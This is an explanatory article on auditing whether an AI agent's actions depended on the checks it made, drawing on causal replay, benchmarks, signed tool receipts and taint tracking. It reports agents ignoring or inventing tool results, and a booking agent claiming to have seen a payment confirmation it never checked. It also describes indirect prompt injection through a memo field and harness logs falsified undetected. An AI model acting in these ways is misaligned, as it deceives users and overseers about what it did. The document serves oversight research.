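# Verifying that an AI agent's action depended on the evidence it gathered

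## What it means for an action to depend on evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model starts with a task and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to search a database, run a program or send a message. When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. The trace of a run records, in order, the messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model wrote down.

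Many tool calls only fetch information. A *consequential action* changes something outside the model, for example by paying a refund, deleting a file or sending an email. Before taking one, an agent often makes another call to check whether the conditions for the action hold. That call is a *verification step*. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) takes this distinction from Kirsh and Maglio, who in 1994 gave the name "epistemic actions" to things people do to see a problem better, such as turning over a whole Rubik's Cube without twisting any of its faces. The person then takes a "pragmatic" action based on what they have seen.

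A verification step is useful only if its result can change what happens next. Suppose a customer reports that a shop charged them twice and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the charge, finds it marked "duplicate", and issues the refund. If the agent would have issued the refund whatever the record contained, the lookup could not have prevented a mistaken one. Yet the trace of that run could be identical to the trace of an agent that would have stopped if the charge had been marked "not duplicate", because a trace contains only the result the lookup returned.

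### Three relations between the lookup and the refund

Timestamps show that the lookup preceded the refund, but that does very little to establish that the refund depended on the lookup. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and connect the steps of agent runs, defines nine relations that can hold between steps and deliberately excludes temporal order. It calls adjacency in a log "an artifact of ordering, not a dependency".

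The lookup may also have *supported* the refund, meaning that before the agent paid, it had observed the facts the refund requires, about the right charge. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a duplicate-charge refund as an example, and its benchmark, SafeActBench, scores agents on this relation. To refund charge C2, the agent needs evidence that C2 is a duplicate, that it is currently eligible and that the amount is right. Looking up charge C1 provides none of this evidence, even if C1 happens to have the same values. A third party can judge support by comparing the results with the conditions for the action, without a theory of how the model works.

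The refund may also have *depended* on the lookup, meaning that with a different result the agent would have acted differently, or at least would have been less likely to refund. An investigator can't determine this from the contents. Wang and colleagues class dependence as a counterfactual relation, which an investigator tests by removing or altering the result and running the agent again. Support and dependence can each occur without the other. If the agent had all but decided on the refund before the lookup, the result can support the refund even though the refund didn't depend on it. If the agent looks up C1 by mistake, reads "duplicate" and refunds C2 because of that, the refund depends on a result that doesn't support it.

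Philosophers describe a similar gap. A person can have good reason to believe something and yet believe it for some other reason, or not believe it at all. Having justification for a belief is called propositional justification, and believing justifiedly is called doxastic justification (Silva and Oliveira, *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*). The basing relation links a belief to the reason for which someone holds it, and most of the analyses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* treat it as some kind of causal link. But causation alone isn't enough. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea on their leg and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but isn't evidence for it. Something similar can happen to an agent. A lookup might return a record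 so long that the refund policy drops out of the text the model can read, and the agent then issues a refund. The lookup result would have caused the refund without serving as evidence for it.

### Dependence as the effect of an intervention

Let E be the content of the lookup's result, e the value "duplicate" and e′ the value "not duplicate". Dependence is the difference between two probabilities of acting:

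D = P(act | do(E = e)) − P(act | do(E = e′))

In Judea Pearl's notation, do(·) denotes an intervention, in which an experimenter sets the result by hand and leaves everything before it unchanged. Ordinary logs can't replace an intervention. Refunds are probably more common in a shop's logs after "duplicate" than after "not duplicate", but customers with real duplicates may also write more convincing complaints, with dates and amounts, and those complaints could be causing the refunds without the lookup having any effect.

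*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model, in which a mechanism produces each variable from earlier ones. It defines five operations on a step, one of which replaces the observation the agent received. After the replacement, the agent chooses every later step again. Because the agent's language model samples text with some randomness, a single re-run is weak evidence, so the method re-runs the later steps K times to estimate the distribution of outcomes.

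Suppose the experimenter restarts the refund agent 20 times from the moment the lookup returns "duplicate", and 20 times from the same moment with the result changed to "not duplicate". If the agent refunds in 19 and 18 runs respectively, D is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the lookup result made little difference in these runs. If the counts are 19 and 2, D is 0.85. These figures are rough because 20 runs a side is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.15 to 0.26 with counts of 19 and 18, and from about 0.58 to 0.93 with counts of 19 and 2. With this many runs, the experimenter can distinguish an agent that mostly ignores the record from one that mostly follows it, but can't distinguish D = 0.05 from D = 0.

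The unaltered result also gets 20 re-runs, even though the original run is on file, because this agent fails to refund one time in 20 when the record is unaltered. A single altered run that ends without a refund might therefore be due only to random sampling. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol that diagnoses failed runs by replacing one of the agent's actions and continuing, has the same safeguard. It replays the agent's original action through the same process with fresh samples and treats that as the placebo.

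Keeping the rest of the run fixed is also harder than the notation suggests. Before changing anything, *ReplayRCA* re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each observation matches the original byte for byte. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares replay methods and notes that *Causal Agent Replay* gives no figure for how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions. It adds that REFLECT, which inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation, does not measure the fidelity of its replays either. If the restored state differs from the original and nobody notices, D will include the effect of that difference.

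The value of D also depends on what counts as the act. An agent may copy an amount, such as $49.99, straight from the record into the refund call. "A refund of $49.99" then depends heavily on the lookup, since a different amount in the record would have produced a different refund, but "some refund of this charge" may not depend on it at all. Wang and colleagues keep separate relations for what caused a step to happen and what shaped its arguments. The first relation matters when checking the decision to pay, and a matching amount in the trace is weak evidence of it.

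A value of D is incomplete without the alternative result e′, because the agent's action may differ from one alternative to another. The alternative could be "not duplicate", "record not found" or a timeout, and an agent could stop at an explicit "not duplicate" but still pay after a timeout. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the general point with Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. Otherwise she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, and "would the headache have gone anyway?" has no precise meaning until someone picks one of these.

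### From a rate to one past refund

D describes what the agent tends to do from a given point. An auditor usually has a narrower question, which is whether an agent that saw "duplicate" and paid would have paid on that occasion had the record read "not duplicate". Dawid and colleagues distinguish the effects of causes (whether Ann should take an aspirin) from the causes of effects (whether the aspirin she took made her headache go away). They show that even excellent trial data on the effects of causes do not fully settle questions about the causes of effects.

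Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the quantity the auditor wants. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. With p for the refund rate after "duplicate" and q for the rate after "not duplicate", their bounds are

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

| Refunds after "duplicate" | Refunds after "not duplicate" | D | Bounds on PN |
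|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.89 to 0.95 |

The range can be derived by counting runs. Suppose there are 100 runs, each with a fixed response to each result. With rates of 0.95 and 0.90, 95 of the runs refund on "duplicate" and 90 refund on "not duplicate". At least 5 runs refund only on "duplicate", because 95 exceeds 90 by 5. At most 10 do, because only 10 withhold the refund on "not duplicate". The past run is one of the 95 that refunded on "duplicate", so the chance that it was one that would refund only on "duplicate" is between 5/95 and 10/95. More re-runs can't show where in that range the chance falls, because each run shows its response to only one result. The range is narrow here because the rates are extreme. In the aspirin trial that Dawid and colleagues use, 30% recover with the drug and 12% without it, and the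 same reasoning puts the probability that aspirin cured Ann between 0.6 and 1.

The bounds assume what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, or no confounding, which means that how the agent would respond to either result is independent of which result it received. Logs pooled from different customers would often violate this assumption. A replay from one fixed history is more likely to satisfy it, because the database supplied the result and the sampler's later randomness is unrelated to the database. The past run must also resemble the re-runs, a condition that Dawid and colleagues call highly restrictive for people. An agent restarted from its own recorded history comes much closer to meeting this condition than a person compared with strangers in a drug trial, though the provider may have changed the model since. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, put the same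 decisions to one hosted model twice, five days apart, and got matching choices in 96.3% of 2,783 cases.

If the auditor also assumes monotonicity, meaning that no run would refund on "not duplicate" but decline on "duplicate", the range narrows to its lower bound, which is 0.053 with counts of 19 and 18 and 0.895 with counts of 19 and 2. This assumption is plausible for a refund agent, though an agent that misreads its records could violate it. The formula also treats p and q as known. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) warns that the bounds have statistical uncertainty of their own, which matters with only 20 runs. If 17 runs had refunded on "not duplicate" instead of 18, the bounds would have been 0.11 to 0.16, with the lower bound about doubled.

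Unlike Ann, a language model gets its randomness from a sampler, so one could hold the sampler's noise fixed, change the record and see what that same run would have produced. The answer, however, depends on the assumed form of the sampler. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes that the sampler adds random noise to a score for each possible token (a word or piece of a word) and picks the highest, and it infers the noise from the finished text. As the paper stresses, this answers a different question from an intervention with fresh samples. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that picked token "A" at odds of 0.6 to 0.4. If a change in the input moves the odds to 0.7 to 0.3, this kind of sampler is certain to pick "A" again. For a single choice between refunding and declining, that property has the same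 effect as monotonicity. The method therefore gives a definite answer instead of a range partly because it builds in the assumption that Tian and Pearl leave optional.

### Where the number misleads

Sometimes the lookup adds nothing. If the customer has pasted in a bank statement that shows both charges, the agent would issue the refund with or without the record. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, found that this was common in two agents that answer questions about images by writing and running code. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable without them, either by the same agent with its tools switched off or by a separately trained model that had never seen a tool call. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. In one run, the agent's code only reloaded the original picture. These questions had fixed answers and some were easy, so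 the percentages are weak evidence about refunds. There is also evidence that a model can choose an action very early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases decode from a model's internal activations whether it would call a tool, before it had written any reasoning.

A redundant lookup can still affect the agent's action. The agent with the bank statement might refund just as readily when the record is missing, but withhold the refund when the record reads "not duplicate". D is then near zero for the first alternative and large for the second. The large value matters for a safety check, because the check is meant to catch cases where the customer is wrong.

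Overdetermination, where either of two sources would be enough to produce the action, is a harder case. Suppose the agent checks both the shop's ledger and the payment processor's log, and both read "duplicate". It refunds with probability 0.95 if at least one source shows a duplicate and 0.10 if neither does. Deleting either entry alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so each source has a D of zero, and anyone testing them one at a time would conclude that the agent acts on neither. Deleting both gives a D of 0.85. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a five-legged table, which can stand on its four corner legs or on the one in the middle. One remedy is to intervene on both sources together. *Causal Agent Replay* also estimates Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. Here each source would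 receive 0.425. The result also depends on how the experimenter removes a source. If the experimenter changes the ledger entry to "not duplicate" instead of deleting it, the two sources conflict, and an agent that stops at conflicts would show a large D where deletion showed none.

In most runs, the check comes out as expected. The customer said the charge was a duplicate, the record confirms it, and the agent carries on. Such a run can't show whether the agent is responsive to evidence, because responsive and unresponsive agents would act differently only if the record contradicted the customer. There is reason to worry about what agents do in that case. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. On a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs and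 used it in 37–50%. On tasks with everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation offering the complete solution in 97.54% of runs and requested it in 0.53%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents use their surroundings to fetch information they expect and seldom to revise a plan. The experiment is a little odd as a test of that, since a file that gives away the answer might look like something to leave alone. A "not duplicate" on a refund request is a much more ordinary surprise, and whether agents respond to it has to be tested directly.

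An agent can also respond to having checked, whatever the check returned. Suppose it refunds in 5 of 20 runs when it makes no lookup, in 19 of 20 when the lookup returns "duplicate" and in 18 of 20 when it returns "not duplicate". The refund rate is 0.70 higher with a "duplicate" result than with no lookup, but nearly all of that difference comes from making the lookup, and D for the result is only 0.05. Statisticians call the two parts of such a split direct and indirect effects. Both arms must contain the lookup for D to measure the effect of the result alone.

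An action can also depend on evidence that the model misread. If a record has an empty "duplicate_of" field and the agent takes the field's presence as confirmation of a duplicate, the refund still depends on the record. When the misreading reverses the meaning, D is large and negative. A correct action is poor evidence that the model read correctly. Li and colleagues asked eighteen systems, most of them built to pick quickly from a list of options, for the next action in a recorded state and separately for facts about that state, such as whether the last action had worked. The six most accurate systems still chose the right action in 62–70% of the states where they got at least one fact wrong. Also, 73–85% of their wrong actions came in states where they got every tested fact right, so testing whether a model knows what a record contains doesn't show whether it acts on that knowledge.

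### Why dependence is not the same as good judgement

A high D means the result strongly affects the action, whether or not it should. Suppose a fraudster puts a line of text in the charge's memo field telling any agent that reads it to refund at once, and the agent obeys. The refund depends very strongly on the lookup. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and they treat strong dependence on outside text as a warning sign.

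Dependence on a tool result is an unreliable sign of an attack, as Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) show in *Influence Is Not Authority*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up, so the transfer depends on the result, but it is legitimate because the user chose Alice and the tool only supplied a detail. If text in the result redirects the money to Mallory, the transfer still depends on the tool, but the user has not authorised it. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which the action and the user's permission stayed the same, but one needed value moved from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. Some guardrails use a score that compares how much the request and the outside text each contribute to an action. This score shifted towards "attack" in all 24 cases, and the average shift was larger than when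 the action itself became unauthorised.

An operator wants selective dependence from the refund agent. The refund should depend on whether this charge is a duplicate and still eligible, but not on an instruction in the memo field or a lookup of someone else's charge. Each value of D covers one field and one alternative, so it tests only part of this requirement. The operator still has to decide from the refund policy and the customer's request which facts should matter, because re-runs cannot determine that.

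## What the record of a run can show

A trace is the easiest evidence to start from because the harness usually saves one already. Besides the messages, tool calls, results and written reasoning, Wang and colleagues would record tool permissions, messages between agents, and reads and writes to any memory that persists after the run.

### From a log to a graph

A log puts these items in time order. To work out what came from what, researchers turn the log into a provenance graph. They usually start from PROV-DM, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. The graph's nodes are entities (such as a file), activities (such as running a query) and agents (the people or programs responsible). An edge can mean that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one entity derives from another. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension by Souza and colleagues, represents prompts, model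 responses, decisions and tool calls in the same terms.

A log often records the refund agent's lookup as a single entry. Wang and colleagues split it into the call, which is an event with an actor and a time interval, and the output, which has content that can be compared with other content. A "generate" edge joins the lookup call to the charge record. A "use" edge joins the record to the step that wrote the refund call, because the record was among that step's inputs. If the model copied the amount from the record, a "derive" edge joins the two values. Separate types of edge represent support and dependence.

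The harness can record "use" and "generate" edges during the run, but not "support" edges, which require a judgement, or "depend-on" edges, which require re-runs or a method that tracks the flow of information. Wang and colleagues put links that the agent itself reports, such as citations, in a weaker category because a cited source may not support the claim.

Wang and colleagues treat "use" as an over-approximation of dependence, because it includes inputs that made no difference. The over-approximation is large in an agent loop because the model typically rereads the whole conversation before each step, so almost everything earlier in the run gets a "use" edge to the refund.

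### Whether the facts came first

Lin and colleagues automated the judgement about support in SafeActBench, which they released in October 2026. The benchmark has 656 cases from six areas of work, including customer service, infrastructure, and legal and financial operations. In 86 cases the agent only gives a verdict on a proposed action, and in the other 570 it has to investigate with tools. After investigating, the agent should take no action in 175 of these cases, exactly one action in 131, and several linked actions in 264.

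Each action a has a list R(a) of facts that the agent must establish first, which the agent never sees. As the run proceeds, an Evidence Ledger stores each fact together with the call it came from and the object it describes. The rule for support is then short:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a

A fact counts as established only if the task text or an earlier tool result gave valid evidence for it, about the right object in its current state. Without that evidence, the fact does not count even if it is true in the simulated database. The requirement to match the right object also applies to the results of earlier actions. If a refund returns the identifier R42 and the agent must quote it to the customer, an identifier from another refund does not count. A fixed program checks the trace against these rules, without using a language model as judge or reading the agent's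 reasoning.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in a harness associated with its model family and in a shared harness built in the Inspect framework. In single-action episodes where the agent attempted an action, it did so before completing the required investigation between 37.0% and 66.9% of the time. When the agent completed the investigation before acting, nine of the ten configurations succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of episodes, and the tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect, succeeded in 83.3%.

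| Model and harness | Acted too early | Success after complete evidence | Success on all single-action cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 38.8% | 100.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 45.8% | 97.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 37.0% | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 39.1% | 83.3% | 49.6% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 66.9% | 97.7% | 32.1% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 46.3% | 93.2% | 31.3% |

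Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code succeeded whenever it investigated fully and then acted, so early action accounts for nearly all its failures. The first column can mislead when read alone, as the two GLM-5.2 rows show. Moving the model from ZCode to Inspect cut early action by about 20 percentage points, but failures from never acting rose from 1% to 37% of episodes, and overall success hardly changed.

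The agents recognised justified actions far more often than they completed them. Lin and colleagues gave three configurations the complete evidence for 100 of the single-action cases, along with the correct action, and asked whether to permit it. The agents said yes in 95% to 99% of cases, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases on their own. An agent that approved everything would also score well on this test, but all three configurations rejected all 24 actions with invalid arguments. When Lin and colleagues made "yes" and "no" correct equally often and supplied the proposed action in both conditions, most of the gaps shrank to between 5 and 13 percentage points. Part of the original gap therefore probably comes from having to construct the action as well as gather the evidence.

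The accuracy of the early-action figures depends on the lists of required facts. In a blind check of 120 cases, two annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary. Reviewers also judged 300 actions from agents' runs and disagreed with the program on five. Those are good results for this kind of judgement. However, the required investigation can include constraints such as a prescribed source, so in some actions counted as early, the agent may have had the fact but not looked it up in that source.

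The high success rates after complete evidence are weaker evidence that the agents used what they found than they appear to be. Taking the action is correct in all the single-action cases, so an agent that decided on the refund at the start and then made all the lookups out of routine would also score 100%. The 175 cases where the agent should do nothing are a better test, because an agent that ignored what it found would often act. But agents can also avoid acting by giving up early, and they did so in 21.7% to 62.9% of those episodes.

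### Skipped checks behind correct outcomes

Sometimes an agent skips a check and still produces the correct result. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and mentions having booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation with a refund within 24 hours of booking. If the agent cancels without checking the booking time and the customer is telling the truth, the database ends up in the correct state, and a benchmark that compares only final states records a success.

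To find these cases, the IBM researchers used ToolGuard, a system in which a language model converts a written policy into short programs called guards. The guard for cancellations fetches the reservation and compares the booking time with the current time. ToolGuard normally runs its guards before an action and can block the action, but Rabinovich and colleagues ran them on finished traces. Whenever a guard needed a lookup, their method searched the earlier part of the trace for that lookup or another that gives the same information. For example, the agent could have checked that a flight was available by calling a status tool or running a search that lists available flights. The method flagged the action if it found no such lookup.

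*Near-Miss* tested six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Of the runs with a state-changing call, 8.4% to 17.3% ended in the correct state even though the agent had skipped a required check. These rates are much lower than SafeActBench's, but the two are hard to compare. *Near-Miss* counts a skipped check only if the run ended in the correct state, and single-action cases in SafeActBench require 6.5 separate lookups on average, any of which an agent might skip. The models in *Near-Miss*, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also older.

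The step agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status before moving a passenger to it. Rabinovich and colleagues had added the status tool to the benchmark, which may have made it easier to overlook, though a flight search would also have counted as a check. In other runs, the agent relied on out-of-date evidence, reusing the payment method on the original reservation without checking that the customer's account still listed it.

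The rate also depends heavily on the code that searches the trace. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced those labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every real case, but more than half of the runs it flagged were false positives, so the measured rate would have been 17% to 20%.

Without re-runs, a trace can settle whether an action depended on a lookup's result only if the agent had not run that lookup before acting. If the agent never looked up the reservation, or did so only after cancelling it, the result was not in the text the model read before the cancellation, so the cancellation cannot have depended on it. For the same reason, the agent cannot have based the early actions in SafeActBench on the full set of required evidence.

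This reasoning applies only to the missing lookup. The agent may have learned the booking date from another tool, from stored memory or, as here, from the customer, and the cancellation may have depended entirely on that source. Even when a lookup did run, it may have had no effect on the agent's action.

### Results that agents ignore or invent

An agent may run a lookup and then ignore the result or report something else. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures using 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value chosen to differ from the one the model has probably memorised. A response is labelled a skip if the model makes no valid call, an ignored result if it calls the tool but leaves the returned data out of its answer, and a fabrication if it adds structured information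 that the tool never returned. A rule-based program and two language models vote on each label.

Models most often failed by skipping the tool, which the 19 models did in 11.8% to 28.5% of the questions that needed one. Seventeen of the models ignored the tool's result in 0.7% to 5.5% of questions. The other two, both from the older Llama 3.1 family, did so in 11.2% and 30.4%. Fabrication never exceeded 2.5%. The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Soni's poster on the benchmark gives a median of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, excluding the Llama models. Both figures come from the rule-based program alone, which can miss a faithful paraphrase. Still, one would expect the problem in finance, since models have plausible stock prices in memory that compete with the tool's.

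The traces in ToolFailBench are better evidence of dependence than ordinary traces, because Soni chose the tool's output. If a model reports an odd stock price that matches the tool and contradicts what it probably memorized, the price almost certainly came from the tool. A refund decision has only two outcomes, and the record usually agrees with what the agent already expected, so a match between the decision and the record is far weaker evidence. The benchmark also scores written answers to single questions, and an agent might be more or less careful when it is about to move money.

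A tool can also run and return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool and then gave it an unusable result, such as the string "#Zx!!" where an account balance should be. They counted a response as dishonest if the model presented a value without a warning or invented a reason for not giving one. When told to base its answer on the tool's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly old model, responded dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when the tool reported "ok" but had redacted the value.

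*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found a similar pattern in agents that work with files, databases and shells.

In that 2026 study, 6% to 26% of the runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, and partial data caused more of them than outright denials did. Auditors therefore have to read the result of a lookup as well as check that the lookup is in the trace. A lookup that returned "ok" and an empty field may appear at the right time and concern the right charge, but it gave the agent no evidence. Sethi and colleagues also found that a simple remedy, requiring the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering, reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%.

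Agents also report checks that never took place. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes one such run from joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The agent was booking flights in a browser. It clicked "Pay", and the tool's output instructed it to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, and then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number and "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was complete. Someone who read only the agent's messages would think it had checked twice, but the tool calls show that it made each claim without taking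 a new snapshot.

### Signed records and who writes them

Software can make that comparison automatically if it has a record of tool calls that the model cannot forge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a system in which the runtime issues a receipt for every call. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some extracted facts, and hashes of the input and output (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes). The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model must attach a receipt identifier to each factual claim, and a program compares the claim with the receipt. If the model invents a lookup, no valid receipt exists for it.

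Basu's system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts. Basu had inserted these errors into otherwise correct responses, so the rates may not hold for errors that agents make on their own. In the published design, the signature covers the hashes but not the result count or the extracted facts, which the program compares with the model's claims. Someone could therefore alter those fields without invalidating the signature, and an auditor would have to check the original output to notice.

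*Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing outside the agent's process, to a proxy between the agent and its tools. Its receipts distinguish calls that the proxy rejected from calls that ran and failed, and the system checks any claim that the agent changed something before the user sees the reply. Either system should flag the booking agent's claim that it saw a confirmation page, since no snapshot call supports it. The calendar events would pass because the agent did create them. A receipt shows that an action happened, but not what the agent based it on.

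A signature also doesn't show that a record was true when it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log as it wrote it. The log had a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers the entry before it. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed verification, because the hash chain could only detect changes made after the log was written.

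Logs can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects them all, prompts for one, and logs neither the model's reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or a similar kind left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so the gaps don't hide any results that the model read. But they can hide an attempt to check, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent never tried.

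Careful reading of a log often fails to reveal that it has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each. Of three language models, the one that best told altered logs from originals detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of human readers detected 37% of the alterations. Comparing the log with a second one, written outside the harness, worked better. The second log recorded everything that passed between harness and model and every process and file change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, a program that compared the two logs detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check in this way.

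The outside log has two parts, a log of messages to the model and a log of processes. An investigator can use the messages to find what an action could have depended on, because the model acted on what it read, and the process log to check whether that evidence was true. In one experiment, a modified harness changed a failed test into a pass before either the model or the message log received it. The message log therefore contained the false result, but the exit code in the process log showed that the test had failed.

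### Two agents with the same trace

Suppose the record of a run is complete and accurate. It shows that a customer reported a double charge, the agent looked up charge C2, the lookup returned "duplicate, eligible, $49.99", and the agent refunded $49.99 on C2. This trace could have come from agent A, which refunds in 95% of runs after "duplicate" and 10% after "not duplicate". It could equally have come from agent B, which refunds in 95% of runs after "duplicate" and 90% after "not duplicate". SafeActBench's rule would mark the refund as supported for both agents, and the receipts would be valid for both.

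If the two agents write the same messages up to the refund, the probability of the refund is 0.95 for each, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. An auditor who thought A and B equally likely before seeing the trace should still think so afterwards. More traces like this one would not help distinguish A from B, since each has a ratio of 1.

One trace with a different record would help distinguish A from B. When the record is "not duplicate", B refunds nine times as often as A, so a refund multiplies the odds in favour of B by nine. A refusal would multiply the odds in favour of A by nine if the complaints were equally convincing, but ordinary logs don't guarantee that.

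Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark's task context and tool results show what information was available and the trace shows what the agent did, but "neither establishes what the model internally relied on." To test how agents respond to evidence, they ran separate experiments with altered records, which would have been necessary even with more detailed logging. Wang and colleagues advise anyone building an auditable agent to log each step and use the rest of the budget to make runs replayable and to judge support carefully, because even a log of every token would contain no "depend-on" edges.

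## Taint analysis and information-flow control

Wang and colleagues allow dependence to be established in two ways, by re-running the agent or by tracking the flow of information through the run. Security researchers have tracked information flow in ordinary programs for about fifty years. A tracker marks data where it enters a program (the *source*), passes the mark on to whatever the program computes from that data, and looks for marks at a sensitive operation (the *sink*). Tracking done while the program runs is called taint analysis. In the refund example, the lookup is the source and the refund call is the sink. Security researchers designed the method to show that data had *not* reached a sink, and a mark on the refund call gives an auditor much weaker evidence of dependence than the lack of a mark gives of independence.

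### Denning's lattice of labels

The theory of information-flow control began with the problem of keeping secrets on shared computers. An access rule can stop a clerk from opening a secret file, but a program allowed to read the file could copy its contents into one the clerk can open. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) applies rules to the movement of information instead. Each stored object has a security class, or label, and a flow relation specifies which moves are allowed, where A → B means that information labelled A may flow into an object labelled B.

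When a program combines two values, the result takes the *join* of their labels. The join, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label that both A and B may flow into. In one of Denning's examples, the labels are subsets of {medical, financial, criminal}. A value computed from a medical record and a financial record has the label {medical, financial} and may go only into an object with at least those two properties. If a program computes b from inputs a₁ to aₙ, the flow is secure only if

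label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) → label(b)

Under mild assumptions, labels that combine in this way form a structure that mathematicians call a lattice.

The join depends on which inputs went into a calculation, but not on what the calculation does with them. Denning's reason is that if the rules forbade c := a but allowed c := a + b, a program could set b to zero and copy a anyway, so the sum has to carry a's label. The same rule gives c := a − a the label of a, although c is zero whatever a contains.

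### Copying a value and choosing a branch

In this five-line program, a value from the record travels to the refund call:

```
record = lookup("C2")             # source: marked
amount = record["amount"]         # copied, so marked
fee = 0
total = amount - fee              # computed from a marked value, so marked
refund("C2", total)               # sink: a marked value arrives
```

In the next one, the record only decides which branch the program takes:

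```
record = lookup("C2")             # source: marked
decision = "decline"
if record["status"] == "duplicate":
    decision = "refund"           # a constant, so not marked
act("C2", decision)               # sink: no mark arrives
```

Denning calls the first kind of influence an explicit flow and the second an implicit flow. In the second program, the record alone determines whether the customer gets the money, but tracing copies and calculations doesn't reveal this because the word "refund" was already in the program's text. An implicit flow also occurs when the branch does not run. If the status is "not duplicate", the fourth line never executes, but anyone who sees "decline" at the end still learns what the record didn't contain.

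A tracker can follow implicit flows by adding the condition's label to everything the program assigns inside the branch. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an early design that Denning describes, does this by giving the program's current position a label. The machine raises that label when the program enters a branch and restores the previous label when the program leaves.

Most practical trackers don't go that far. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) modifies Android to follow personal data through apps. It stores a 32-bit tag beside each variable, which allows 32 kinds of mark, and logs when marked data leaves the phone. Of 30 popular apps tested in 2010, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers. TaintDroid follows only explicit flows. To follow implicit ones, it would have to work out which variables each branch could have changed. For existing apps, that estimate has to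 be so cautious that Enck and colleagues expect "rampant overtainting and false alerts".

Over-tainting means marking data that the source didn't influence, and under-tainting means missing data that it did. TaintDroid has both problems. It under-taints when a malicious app uses an implicit flow, so such an app can evade it. It over-tainted data when it tracked the subscriber number on a phone's SIM card, which includes codes for the country and network. Android uses those codes as settings when it sends other data between apps, and TaintDroid normally keeps one taint tag per message. Every message containing the codes was therefore tainted as a whole, and the taint spread to other data.

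TaintDroid's under-tainting is a serious problem for an auditor because it misses the effect a verification step is supposed to have, which is to determine whether the action happens. A tracker of this kind would mark a refund amount copied from the record, but it would not mark the decision to pay as dependent on the record.

### Proving that nothing got through

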